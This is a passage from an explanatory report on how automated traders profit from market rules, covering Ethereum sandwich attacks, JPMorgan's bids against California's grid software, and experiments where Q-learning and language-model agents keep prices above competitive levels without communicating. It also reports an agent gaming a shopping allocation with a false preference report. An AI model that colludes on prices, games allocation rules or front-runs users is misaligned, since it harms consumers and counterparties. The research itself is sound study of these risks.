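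Much of this profit comes from automated market makers, which are pools of two assets that set prices by formula. In the most common version, the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars must stay the same after every trade. If a pool holds 100 tokens and $9,702, the product is 970,200. Buying one token leaves 99, so the pool must then hold $9,800 to keep the product the same, and the buyer pays the $98 difference.

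An attacker who sees this order waiting can put one trade in front of it and another behind it. This is a sandwich.

| Order in the block | Tokens in pool | Dollars in pool | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 100 | 9,702 | |
| Attacker buys one token | 99 | 9,800 | Attacker pays $98 |
| User buys one token | 98 | 9,900 | User pays $100 |
| Attacker sells one token | 99 | 9,800 | Attacker receives $100 |

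The user pays $2 more and the attacker makes $2. The pool ends up as it would have without the attack. Buying a token and immediately selling it back would earn nothing, so this pool doesn't have the flaw that made the square-root market profitable for a lone trader. The profit comes from the user buying between the attacker's purchase and sale. If the pool charged a 0.3% fee per trade, the attacker would still keep about $1.40.

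The attacker takes hardly any risk, because all three trades happen in one block in a known order. The user can set a price limit, and a limit of $98.50 would have forced the attacker to buy less. But if the limit is too tight, the order will fail whenever the price moves for ordinary reasons.

Philip Daian and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2020). As Aldridge recounts, they documented bots that bid up transaction fees to get ahead of other people's trades. They also warned that these profits could destabilise the blockchain. If reordering an old block paid more than adding a new one, the people running the computers that maintain the record would have a reason to rewrite it.

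### Who keeps the profit

Since 2022, Ethereum has largely divided the work of making a block. Specialised builders choose and order the transactions, and a validator, one of the participants who maintain the record, proposes the finished block. This lets a small validator sell the right to order a block without finding MEV itself. Under this arrangement, an attacker pays a builder to include the sandwich, and builders bid against one another to have the validator propose their block.

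Most of the profit therefore passes from attackers to builders. TodayOnChain, summarising data from the analytics firm EigenPhi, reported more than 95,000 sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025, which cost traders about $60 million, or roughly $630 per attack. Builders took most of this money, leaving attackers a margin of about 5%. At that rate, the attacker in the example would keep about 10 cents of the $2, and the user would be no better off.

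An Ethereum block resembles a batch auction because both collect orders for a fixed time and then process them together, but Aldridge points to two differences that reverse the effect. Trades in a block don't share a single price, so the price of each depends on the trades before it, and the builder sees the orders before arranging them. Batching orders doesn't protect anyone if position within the batch still affects the price.

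Monthly losses from sandwich attacks nevertheless fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million over the same year, even though trading on these markets grew. One likely reason is that users now send most orders to builders privately. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, on the forum of the research company Flashbots, puts the share at 85% of trades and 95% of volume on decentralised exchanges. A private order's safety still depends on the honesty of whoever receives it. *Sandwiched and Silent*, a study by Davide Mancino and Davide Rezzoli described in the MEV Letter, found that private routing doesn't guarantee protection on every exchange.

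Profit figures for individual attacks can also be badly wrong. The Flashbots post examined a sandwich attack from March 2026 with a displayed profit of $2.36 million, although one of its two victims had lost about $13. The post traced the profit figure to errors in analysing trades in very small pools.

About 70% of the attacks in the EigenPhi data came from one bot operator, jaredfromsubway.eth. According to The Defiant's *Jaredfromsubway.eth, Ethereum's Most Active Sandwich Bot, Drained for $7.5M Over the Weekend*, someone baited the operator's bot with 66 fake tokens over several weeks and took more than $7.5 million from it. A program that reliably pursues one kind of profit is predictable, so another trader can exploit it.

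A more thorough remedy is to give every trade in a block the same price, an idea Aldridge traces to work by Canidio and Fritsch (2023). The attacker's purchase and sale then cancel out exactly, wherever the user's order falls in the block. Developers have also been working to add the division between builders and validators to Ethereum's rules. Extropy, a blockchain firm, reported in late 2025 that this work had run into a "free option problem", in which a builder that has won the right to a block can still back out if prices move against it. That could give builders a new way to profit from the rules.

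### JPMorgan's power plants

In the electricity case, traders profited from the way grid operators paid power plants, without racing anyone or controlling the order of trades. California's operator, CAISO, buys most of its power a day ahead and adjusts on the day itself. Its software compares the plants' bids and picks the cheapest combination. A gas plant can't run below a certain minimum output, and it may lose money if CAISO calls on it and the market price then turns out low. CAISO therefore covers any shortfall between a plant's market revenue and its bid with a make-whole payment.

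JPMorgan got the rights to several inefficient gas plants in California when it took over the bank Bear Stearns, but another company was renting them until at least the end of 2010. Partly to gain experience of the market first, JPMorgan took short-term rights to two other California plants from January 2010. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), in which the US energy regulator settled its case against the bank, describes how these two became profitable. At first they lost money. CAISO rarely called on either plant, and power from one of them cost about $45 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to produce, while the market price averaged $30 to $35.

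In September 2010 the traders began asking about $90 per MWh for the minimum output of 91 MWh, which was twice the cost and the most the rules allowed. They bid −$30 for anything above the minimum, offering to pay CAISO to take the power. In a simplified calculation, another 100 MWh at −$30 would bring the average down to about $27, so the plant looked cheap and the software chose it. The next day the traders bid slightly above the current price, and CAISO told the plant to run only at its minimum. JPMorgan bought back the extra power it had sold instead of producing it.

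CAISO then had to pay $90 for the minimum output. At that level of output, one factor in the payment formula fell to zero, and JPMorgan received its full bid on top of the market revenue for the same power. On 22 September 2010 one plant earned $71,962 in the market and spent $106,567 on gas and other costs, a loss of $34,605. A make-whole payment of $159,987 turned this into a profit of $125,382. An internal forecast projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the method kept working at all of JPMorgan's California plants.

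FERC's investigators identified 12 strategies in all, in California and the Midwest. They exploited different rules, as these three examples show.

| Rule | JPMorgan's bid | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software respects how slowly a plant can reduce its output | −$30 late in the evening, then $999 from midnight to 2 a.m. | CAISO paid $999 when the market price was about $12 |
| A plant, once chosen, runs for at least its stated minimum time | Minimum time raised from 4 hours to 20 after the plant was chosen, mostly at $1,000 | A human operator blocked about $2.5 million in payments for $123,000 worth of gas |
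| The software also allows for gradual increases in output | About $10 and up to $178 in alternate hours | The Midwest operator's system withheld the extra payments, and JPMorgan lost $139,000 |

The traders learned much as a reinforcement-learning agent does, by submitting bids, receiving daily reports on what the software had accepted, and adjusting. FERC's investigators concluded that after such tests JPMorgan could usually predict what the software would do. The failed attempt in the last row cost little compared with what the successful ones earned.

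Closing the niche took several attempts. FERC approved all five urgent rule changes that the two grid operators requested in 2011 and 2012, but JPMorgan began 10 of the 12 strategies while investigators were looking into its bids. CAISO also corrected the payment formula and recalculated past payments. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected repayments from power traders at $52 million.

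JPMorgan paid a penalty of $285 million and gave up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. FERC objected that the bids were designed to look economic to the software while losing money at market prices, and said that no list of forbidden tricks could be complete. One could argue that the operators' bad rules were to blame, because most of the bids were in a form the market allowed and the order identifies a breach of a specific market rule only for the false minimum running time. FERC's view seems better for a firm that kept inventing new versions of its strategy, but it relies on showing what the bids were for. Internal forecasts and presentations helped to show this for JPMorgan, but a learning agent might leave no comparable evidence.

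### Which features would recur in markets for AI agents

All three markets paid for a particular kind of message, whether or not the sender had done anything useful. A trader could earn money by getting an order in first or by placing it next to a user's trade, and a power plant could earn it by looking cheap to a program. A learning agent could probably find the last two kinds of profit more easily than it could learn to spoof, because the counterparty is a fixed procedure that doesn't become suspicious, the results arrive within a day or within seconds, and many failed attempts cost little. Learning would help less in speed races, which depend more on hardware.

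More competition didn't protect the public in either of the first two cases. It led to more spending on speed or larger payments to builders, while investors and users kept paying. The better remedies removed the advantage. When everyone trades at a single auction price, arriving first no longer matters. Paying a plant its verified costs would similarly reduce the gain from an inflated bid, although someone would have to verify those costs.

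Markets for AI agents will have to make the same choices. Aldridge observes that agents already have common standards for using tools, making payments and proving their identity, but none for deciding who gets something scarce when many agents want it. If a seller serves the first request it receives, agents will have a reason to race. An operator that can see the requests and choose their order could sell good positions, as block builders do. A market that guarantees to cover suppliers' declared costs, for example for computing power, would encourage the kind of bids JPMorgan made.

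Some agents already trade on blockchains, where other traders can act on an agent's order before it goes through and nobody can reverse the trade afterwards. Algithami (2026) warns in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* that agents should treat the public list of pending transactions as hostile.

Rules written for agents can have the same kind of weakness. Aldridge tested one in a simulation in which ten shopping agents competed for ten different headphones. Each agent reported how much weight it gave to six features, such as sound quality, and an algorithm assigned the products. One agent did worse than it would have under random assignment. A blind search through 200,000 alternative reports found a false one that raised that agent's result by 33.6 points; the average result across agents was about 147. The search required only the chance to try many reports and see the result of each, not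 an understanding of the algorithm.

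## How independent agents learn to coordinate

A spoofer or a fast trader can exploit a market alone, but some profits depend on rivals' restraint. Sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, and traders who share private information earn more if none of them trades on it too heavily. Each could earn even more for a while by cutting its price or trading more, so human competitors usually have to talk to each other to sustain the arrangement. In simulations, learning agents quite often keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, which is called tacit collusion. Sometimes they do this by punishing rivals that deviate, and sometimes it happens because they all make the same mistake.

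### Two sellers that never talk

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) provides the best-known demonstration. Two Q-learning programs sold similar products that each cost 1 to make, and both set a price every period. Customers tended to buy the cheaper product, or nothing if both were expensive. If each seller chooses the most profitable price given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both products would charge about 1.93. The table gives the profits calculated from the study's demand formula.

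| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.65 | 1.93 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

A seller that undercuts its rival gains 0.07 for one period. If the rival then cuts its own price and both charge 1.47 in the next period, the undercutter loses 0.12. Even a one-period punishment therefore makes undercutting unprofitable, provided the seller values next period's profit almost as much as this period's. The programs had access to past prices and learned strategies of this kind without being programmed to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and over several periods both returned to the high price.

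Researchers usually report such results on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A high Δ doesn't prove that agents are punishing each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites research arguing that some seemingly collusive results arise because agents stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. Other work it cites found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it didn't charge. To find out why profits are high, researchers need a further test, such as forcing one agent to deviate and observing how the other responds.

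### Traders with the same information

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, moved the question to a trading market. Every period, a new short-lived asset trades, such as an option about to expire. Its value varies around an average of 1. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Two speculators, each a Q-learning agent, know exactly what the asset will pay.
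- Noise traders buy or sell at random, for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Slow investors sell when the price is above 1 and buy when it is below, without asking why it moved. They could be pension funds hedging a risk or individuals following price charts.
- A market maker sees only the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. It sets a price that balances the cost of holding the asset against the error in the price.

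A speculator that buys earns the asset's value minus its price on each share. In the main version of the simulation, slow investors respond so strongly to price that each share bought raises the price by only about 0.002. Without noise, the paper's formulas give these results for an asset worth 2.

| Speculators' behaviour | Shares each buys | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
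| Both act as a cartel | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One breaks ranks | 188 and 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Competing speculators push the price closer to the true value of 2, which helps the market but lowers their profits. A cartel buys less and keeps the price low.

### Punishment when the price is clear

When there is little noise, agents can infer from the price how heavily the speculators traded. If the asset was worth 2 and the price was 1.50, both must have traded cautiously, whereas a price of 1.63 means at least one did not. Each agent can observe the previous price and value, so it can learn to trade cautiously after a price like 1.50 and heavily after one like 1.63. Economists call this a price-trigger strategy and had worked out the theory for human cartels by the 1980s. In the example, a speculator that trades heavily while the other is cautious gains about 8, then loses about 7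 in each period of competition that follows, so two such periods are enough to deter it.

Dou and colleagues offer a rough account of how the agents learn to coordinate. During exploration, each agent faces a rival that acts at random, and heavy trading looks best on average. As exploration fades, both agents therefore trade heavily and settle into competition. They rarely try cautious trading after that, so their estimates of its value still date from the exploration phase.

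Suppose that, after a modest price movement, an agent values heavy trading at 1,250 and cautious trading at 1,240. When it trades heavily, the agents compete and it earns 55.6 a period, worth about 1,110 in the long run with a discount factor of 0.95. Once its estimate for heavy trading falls below 1,240, the agent switches to cautious trading. If its rival does the same, both earn 62.5 a period, worth 1,250 in the long run, which reinforces the choice. After a large price movement, the agents still prefer heavy trading. This behavior is left over from the competitive phase, and it works as punishment even if neither agent knows that it is punishing a rival.

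The direct evidence comes from experiments that disturbed agents after they had finished learning. The researchers first added an unexpected noise order. When it was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the agents didn't react. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% led them to trade more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more heavily in the period after that. A threshold rule would produce this pattern. The researchers then forced one agent to trade more than it otherwise would have. That agent earned more in that period, but both agents then traded heavily and earned less than usual.

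In the most convincing test, the agents could no longer observe the previous price. They therefore couldn't detect a deviation, and their extra profit fell to zero.

### Caution when the price is noisy

When noise traders' orders are large, the speculators can no longer infer each other's trades from the price, so punishment can't work. The agents still earn profits well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more heavily in this setting, the other didn't react, and the first returned to its old behaviour.

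These agents trade cautiously because they undervalue heavy trading. Suppose noise moves the price by 0.2 against the speculators. One that has bought 167 shares earns 33 less, and one that has bought 125 earns 25 less, so bad luck reduces earnings more under heavy trading. After a run of bad luck, the agent's estimate for heavy trading drops and it stops trading that way, so it never gets the results that would correct the estimate. After a run of good luck, the estimate is too high, but the agent keeps trading heavily and later results bring the estimate back down.

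More experience doesn't solve this by itself, because the learning rate α makes older results fade from the estimate. With α = 0.01, each new result gets 1% of the weight. An agent may have tried an action more than a million times during exploration, but its estimate mostly reflects the last few hundred tries.

Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. It is easier to break up. When α was very close to zero, so that the agents learned slowly but accurately, most of the extra profit disappeared. An accurate learner facing an inaccurate one could earn more than its share of a perfect cartel's profit, which gives each firm a reason to improve its agent. But if both firms do so, both earn less. When the agents could choose α as well as their trades, they tended to settle on high values, which made their learning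 less accurate.

### What the collusion costs, and whom

In the low-noise market, Δ was about 0.75, meaning the agents captured about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. A perfect cartel of two earns only an eighth more than two competitors in this market, so the agents' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Δ fell as noise increased, then rose again once the shared bias replaced punishment as the main source of the extra profit.

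The paper finds that collusion makes prices less informative and markets less liquid. By its formulas, a Δ of 0.75 means the agents moved halfway from competitive to cartel orders. An asset worth 2 would then trade at about 1.58, compared with 1.67 under competition. Price informativeness would be about 23% lower than under competition. The paper defines it as the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders.

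The paper measures liquidity by how little of a noise trader's order the market maker ends up holding. Liquidity falls by this measure, but price impact, which is what most traders would notice, barely changes in this market because the slow investors absorb almost all of every order whatever the speculators do.

Each of the two speculators earned about 54 a period with either low or high noise. With low noise, the slow investors lost the whole 108. With high noise, they lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20, and the paper concludes that collusive profits then come partly from noise traders. That seems doubtful, because the noise traders would lose the same amount if the speculators competed. Their average loss is the price impact per share times the variance of their orders, which here is 0.002 × 100², or 20. Collusion accounts for about 10 of the 108, and the slow investors bear that loss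 in both cases. Competing speculators would have earned the other 98 because they know more.

In the low-noise market, Δ fell and prices became more accurate as speculators were added from four upwards. But larger groups can also harm a market. In simulations by Gufler and colleagues, each AI trader's experiments added noise to the prices the others were learning from. When many traders interacted, the market was less efficient and less liquid, with no gain to the traders, who earned less than fully informed traders would have.

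### Pushing a price up together

Collusion of this kind slows a price's movement toward its correct value. In another study by the same three economists, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), agents push the price past that value. These speculators are trained by reinforcement learning with an explicit planning module, which lets them anticipate how a trade made now will change conditions for later trades. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for a European Central Bank forum, contrasts this with the "reactive" Q-learning of the earlier study, in which agents only respond to past outcomes.

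Planning helps most when a trade pays off only as part of a sequence. For example, buying an asset for more than it is worth makes sense only if somebody else will pay even more. In this market feedback traders will, because they buy when the price has risen and sell when it has fallen. Arbitrageurs trade against wrong prices, but limits on how much they can trade stop them from correcting the price fully.

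Suppose, with invented numbers, that an asset is worth 100 and every share traded moves the price by 1.

| Trade | Price movement | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Two speculators buy two shares each | 100 to 104 | 102 |
| Feedback traders see the rise and buy four shares | 104 to 108 | 106 |
| The speculators sell their four shares | 108 to 104 | 106 |
| Feedback traders see the fall and sell their four shares | 104 to 100 | 102 |

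The speculators make 16 between them and the feedback traders lose 16. Price impact is linear here, so without the feedback traders the same purchases and sales would have earned nothing. In Goldstein's price path, the agents amplify the price rise that follows a real increase in the asset's value, then sell until the price settles at the new value. The strategy also works downwards, with the agents selling first and buying back later.

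Dou names two obstacles that make this harder than ordinary collusion. One is time inconsistency, meaning a plan everyone wanted at the start no longer suits them once the bubble exists. At a price of 108, the first speculator to sell gets an average of 107 for its two shares and the second gets 105, so each would like to sell first. If both expect a rush to sell, they may sell before the feedback traders have finished buying, or never start the bubble.

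The other obstacle is that punishment is weak. Colluding sellers can punish a cheat by taking away the high profits it would otherwise have kept earning. But if one speculator fails to join the buying, no large bubble forms, and its partner has little to take away.

The agents overcame both obstacles with what Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". In the earlier study, agents decided whether to punish with a single test of the last price. Under a compounded rule, they presumably test the price at several points and stop cooperating if it rises too little during the buying or falls too soon before the sale. Goldstein confirms only that the mechanism resembles price triggers and needs more to sustain it.

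The agents converged on this strategy when feedback trading was strong. Stronger feedback trading makes the strategy more profitable. In the example, if the feedback traders had bought one share instead of four, the price would have reached only 105 and the speculators would have made 4 instead of 16.

Goldstein thinks regulators may have more reason to worry about this than about ordinary collusion, because it makes prices more volatile and fragile. That seems right unless real feedback traders, like the victims of spoofing, learn from their losses. Even then, new ones might replace them.

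### Agents that arrive already trained

Q-learning agents start out knowing nothing, so they need an enormous number of repetitions, while language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into the pricing market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales, kept short notes on its plans, and had plain-language instructions to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or reveal that the competitor was also a computer program. In runs of 300 periods, pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

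The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents whose instructions repeated that they should focus on long-run profit earned close to monopoly profits. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that a lower price could sell more units.

The agents' notes suggested that they were worried about starting a price war. To test whether this worry affected their prices, the researchers reset a simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run containing reasons to avoid price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the notes alone, since a model's stated reasons may not have caused its action. The agents also tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several periods, though the response weakened over time, much as it had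 with the Q-learners.

Fish and colleagues later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a far more capable model, and the results held. They also found similar behaviour in first-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

A double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post offers, is closer to an order book. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) used language models as the sellers in such a market. The sellers colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. Oversight and pressure from authority figures also affected their behaviour. Because messages increased collusion, the study is partly about open collusion and provides less evidence about agents that never communicate. In simulated shops, LLM agents have even made explicit price agreements.

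### Is it collusion at all?

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say from the start that their agents have no agreement, communication or intent. The economists define collusion by its results, requiring that profits be above the competitive level and that each agent be able to gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense.

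Brown's objection is strongest when agents share a learning bias, because then no agent is responding to what another did. "Coordination" is a loose term for two programs that have independently learned to be too cautious. It fits the price-trigger agents better, since each holds back because of how the other would react. The choice of term may matter a good deal in court, because competition cases generally depend on finding an agreement, but the slow investors pay the same extra amount in either case.

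### Training time and different algorithms

The trading agents took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to stabilize. If each period were one second of a US trading day, that would be about 3 to 8,500 years.

Training in a simulator would solve the problem of time, but it may not produce the same collusion. The price-trigger agents learned together, each adjusting to the other. If two firms trained their agents separately, the agents might not react to the same price movements. Each agent can, however, acquire the bias towards caution alone. LLM agents avoid the problem altogether, because their general knowledge lets them start setting high prices within a few dozen rounds.

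Another objection is that most experiments give every agent the same algorithm, whereas real competitors buy theirs from different suppliers. Dou and colleagues tested this in part by giving their two speculators different learning rates. The speculators still earned substantial extra profits, but both used Q-learning.

Lee ran a stronger test with four language models from different companies, using each company's cheapest tier with as little reasoning as possible. Four firms competed in each market, which makes collusion harder. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each firm earns 0.20. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50 while the others hold theirs, its profit rises to 0.34. Lee tried 11 combinations of models and ran each 20 times for 200 periods.

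When all four firms used the same model, the result depended heavily on the model. Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it, but customers didn't benefit, because the agents' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled.

Mixing the models made no significant difference to collusion on average. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets of the same agents, because Gemini opened with the highest price and the others followed. Gemini gained little from this because its partners priced a few cents lower, and once the market had settled, it cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. DeepSeek earned the most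 in mixed markets, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

Using different suppliers therefore gives little protection against collusion by itself. Lee tested only small models, so the results could well change with stronger ones, but the objection that collusion requires identical algorithms no longer looks convincing for pricing. Nobody has run an equally varied test for trading.

### Does a simulated trader behave like a real one?

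Experiments on people always raise the question of whether subjects would behave the same way in the real world as in the laboratory (external validity). Goldstein argues that this is less of a worry with AI subjects because "they do not know the difference between the two", and calls the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

A Q-learning agent given the same inputs will act the same way whether or not the money is real, but a real market would give it different inputs from those in the trading study. The study's outcome depended on the amount of noise, the number of speculators, the learning rate and whether the agents could see the last price. The study also drew the asset's value from the same distribution in every period, for millions of periods. Real markets change, and an agent's competitors change with them, so an agent might never settle on a strategy for long enough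 to sustain collusion.

The argument fits language models even less well. Fish and colleagues found that changing a few words in the instructions changed the prices, so an experiment with one set of instructions is a weak guide to a firm that uses another. A model trained on economics papers may also recognise a textbook pricing game. The simulations are good evidence that learning agents can collude without communicating, and of how they do it, but they can't show how often it happens in practice.

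### Petrol stations and other field evidence

The closest thing to a field test comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied stations that began using pricing software. Lee reports that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, because one program can't keep prices high while its rival undercuts it.

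No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. The study also can't show what the programs had learned. Two programs that quickly match each other's prices could make undercutting pointless even if a person had written the matching rule. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) found that faster pricing technology can raise prices for every seller when only some of them have it. Speed alone is a less likely explanation in Germany, where one adopter wasn't enough to raise prices. Still, the evidence that pricing software weakened competition is stronger than the evidence that it learned to collude.

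Fish and colleagues cite broader evidence from Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of cause than the petrol study, because firms whose markups were already about to rise may have been the most likely to invest in AI pricing.

A similar study of a trading market would be difficult because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. Petrol stations, by contrast, post their prices under their own names.

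## What happens when many agents crowd into a strategy

Traders who collude have to trade with restraint, which gets harder as more of them join. Most strategies that make money attract newcomers, who copy them or discover them independently. Farmer's *Market force, ecology, and evolution* compares a market to an ecology. A strategy is like a species, the capital invested in it is like the population, and a niche is "a possible flow of money". "Niche" is neutral here, because the money may come from correcting a wrong price or from causing one.

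### How a niche fills up

Suppose a strategy returns 10% a year at first. Each $100 million invested in it lowers that return by one percentage point, because the traders bid up the price of what they all want to buy.

| Total invested | Return | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 9% | $9 million |
| $300 million | 7% | $21 million |
| $500 million | 5% | $25 million |
| $600 million | 4% | $24 million |
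| $800 million | 2% | $16 million |
| $1 billion | 0% | $0 |

Total profit peaks at $25 million, when traders have invested $500 million. A newcomer who then invests another $100 million earns $4 million, but the lower return costs the existing traders $5 million. The newcomer has no reason to care about their loss. If the money has no better use, traders keep entering until they have invested $1 billion and nobody makes a profit.

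A single trader who understood this would stop at $500 million. Several traders who each maximise their own profit invest more in total. If others have invested $800 million, the next trader does best by adding half of the remaining $200 million, so nine such traders end up with $100 million each and a return of 1%. Similarly, Farmer found that one profit-maximising trader halves a predictable price movement, while a large number of them eliminate it.

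If the profit comes from a wrong price, crowding is good for everyone else. In the example, the return reaches zero because the price has become correct. Nine colluding traders could have kept their total investment at $500 million and shared $25 million instead of $9 million, but half the error would have remained. The usual argument for leaving profitable strategies alone is that crowding corrects prices, and it is a strong argument. *Toward a Theory of Marginally Efficient Markets* (1999) describes speculators as providing "a social service without wanting" to.

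The argument doesn't cover every niche. In the speed races on stock exchanges, new entrants reduced each firm's profit but not what investors paid. Entry also takes time. Farmer measured a strategy's quality by its average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of that return. At a ratio of 1, which traders consider good, it takes about four years of results to be reasonably sure the profit isn't luck. A fund that earns 25% a year and reinvests it all then needs about 30 years to grow from $1 million to $1 billion. Farmer concluded that markets take years to decades to become efficient.

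AI agents could shorten both delays. A broker can offer the same agent to millions of customers at once, so capital could enter a strategy much faster than through reinvestment. The time needed to test a strategy is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio, so a very fast strategy with a ratio of 10 would need only about two weeks. Slow strategies would still need years of evidence, and they might become crowded before anyone had that evidence.

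### When more capital destabilises the price

As more traders use a strategy, its niche tends to close if their orders remove the reason for trading. Value investors buy when the price is below what they think the asset is worth, and their buying raises the price toward that value. Trend followers, by contrast, buy because the price has risen, so their buying gives other trend followers a reason to buy.

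But even value investors can destabilise a market if they have too much capital. In Farmer's simplest model, the percentage change in price is proportional to the difference between buy and sell orders. Value investors hold a position proportional to the gap between price and value. If α is the ratio of their capital to the market's liquidity, then without further news:

next price change = −α × last price change

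Suppose an accidental purchase pushes the price 1% above value. With α = 0.5, the value investors' trades move the price by −0.5%, then +0.25%, then −0.125%, and the swings die out. With α = 1.5, the moves are −1.5%, +2.25% and −3.4%, and they keep growing. Each trader responds to a real pricing error, but they all respond to the last price at the same time without allowing for one another's orders.

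Even in the stable case, with α = 0.5, the value investors correct only a third of the error, and the price settles about 0.67% above value. Once they have sold, they hold their positions and stop pushing the price down. Farmer concluded that simple value investing doesn't make prices track value, although some more complicated versions do so weakly.

Trend following creates short trends and then longer swings, because traders who have bought must eventually sell. Farmer and Shareen Joshi simulated a market with 1,200 value investors and 1,200 trend followers. Value investors tend to make price changes reverse and trend followers tend to make them continue, so the two effects cancelled out. Simple tests would have found almost no predictable pattern in prices, yet prices strayed from value, sometimes for decades.

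Farmer also argued that, contrary to common belief, trend followers do not benefit when others use the same strategy. Traders who buy at the same time bid up the price against one another. A trader gains from other buyers only if they buy after it does, which is how the planning agents in the previous section profited from feedback traders.

### Three strategies over 200 years

Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, let the amount of capital behind each strategy change with its results. Their simulated market had one share, one bond and three kinds of investor:

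- Value investors estimated the share's value from past dividends and could hold shares worth up to eight times their own wealth.
- Trend followers traded on the latest change in price.
- Noise traders also had an estimate of value, but a slowly changing random error distorted it. Half of any error typically remained after six years.

Each group reinvested its profits, so a successful strategy grew and affected prices more. On average, wealth moved towards a balance in which noise traders held about 43%, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%. All three then earned about 2.05% a year, almost the same as someone who bought and held the share.

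The researchers measured how growth in each strategy affected the others near this balance. The table converts their estimates into percentage points. Each entry shows how much a group's annual return changes when the group named at the top gains one percentage point of total wealth.

| Effect on the return of | Noise traders grow | Value investors grow | Trend followers grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise traders | −0.009 | +0.009 | +0.008 |
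| Value investors | +0.27 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Trend followers | +0.11 | +0.15 | −0.19 |

Each strategy's returns fell as it grew, and trend followers' returns fell the most. Each strategy also benefited when another grew, because a departure from the balance created errors that the other two could exploit. These effects changed with the division of wealth among the strategies. When value investors held 55% of the wealth, growth in trend following reduced value investors' returns, while growth in value investing still helped trend followers. Scholl and colleagues compare this to the relationship between predator and prey.

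The market's tendency towards a balance didn't keep prices roughly right, because luck moved wealth around much faster than skill did. Suppose one strategy has a return-to-risk ratio of 0.6 and another has 0.5. By the researchers' formula, it would take about 400 years of results to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. Money therefore flowed to strategies that had merely been lucky. After 200 simulated years, the division of wealth was often more than 20% away from the balance.

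Volatility rose with trend followers' wealth and fell with value investors' wealth. The worst episodes came when value investors had suffered sudden losses while trend followers were still rich. Borrowing probably contributed, since only value investors were allowed to borrow, and they had the least capital when it was most needed to correct prices.

The division of wealth accounted for 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. These figures come from fitting an equation to a single 200-year run and comparing it with the same run, so they don't show how well the equation would fit other runs. The model also has only three fixed strategies, whereas in a real market someone might invent a new one to exploit a mispricing that had lasted for decades. But the argument about luck doesn't depend on these details, and it would apply to AI agents whose owners choose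 them by recent profits.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The best-known case of crowding in a real market involved funds that traded by computer model. Many were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly. A rise or fall in the whole market was supposed to have little effect on them.

From Monday 6 to Thursday 9 August 2007, some of the most successful of these funds made record losses, although the overall stock market moved relatively little on the Tuesday and Wednesday. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) cites press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month. A Renaissance Technologies fund had lost 8.7% and a Highbridge fund 18%, while a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Much of the movement in share prices reversed on Friday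 10 August.

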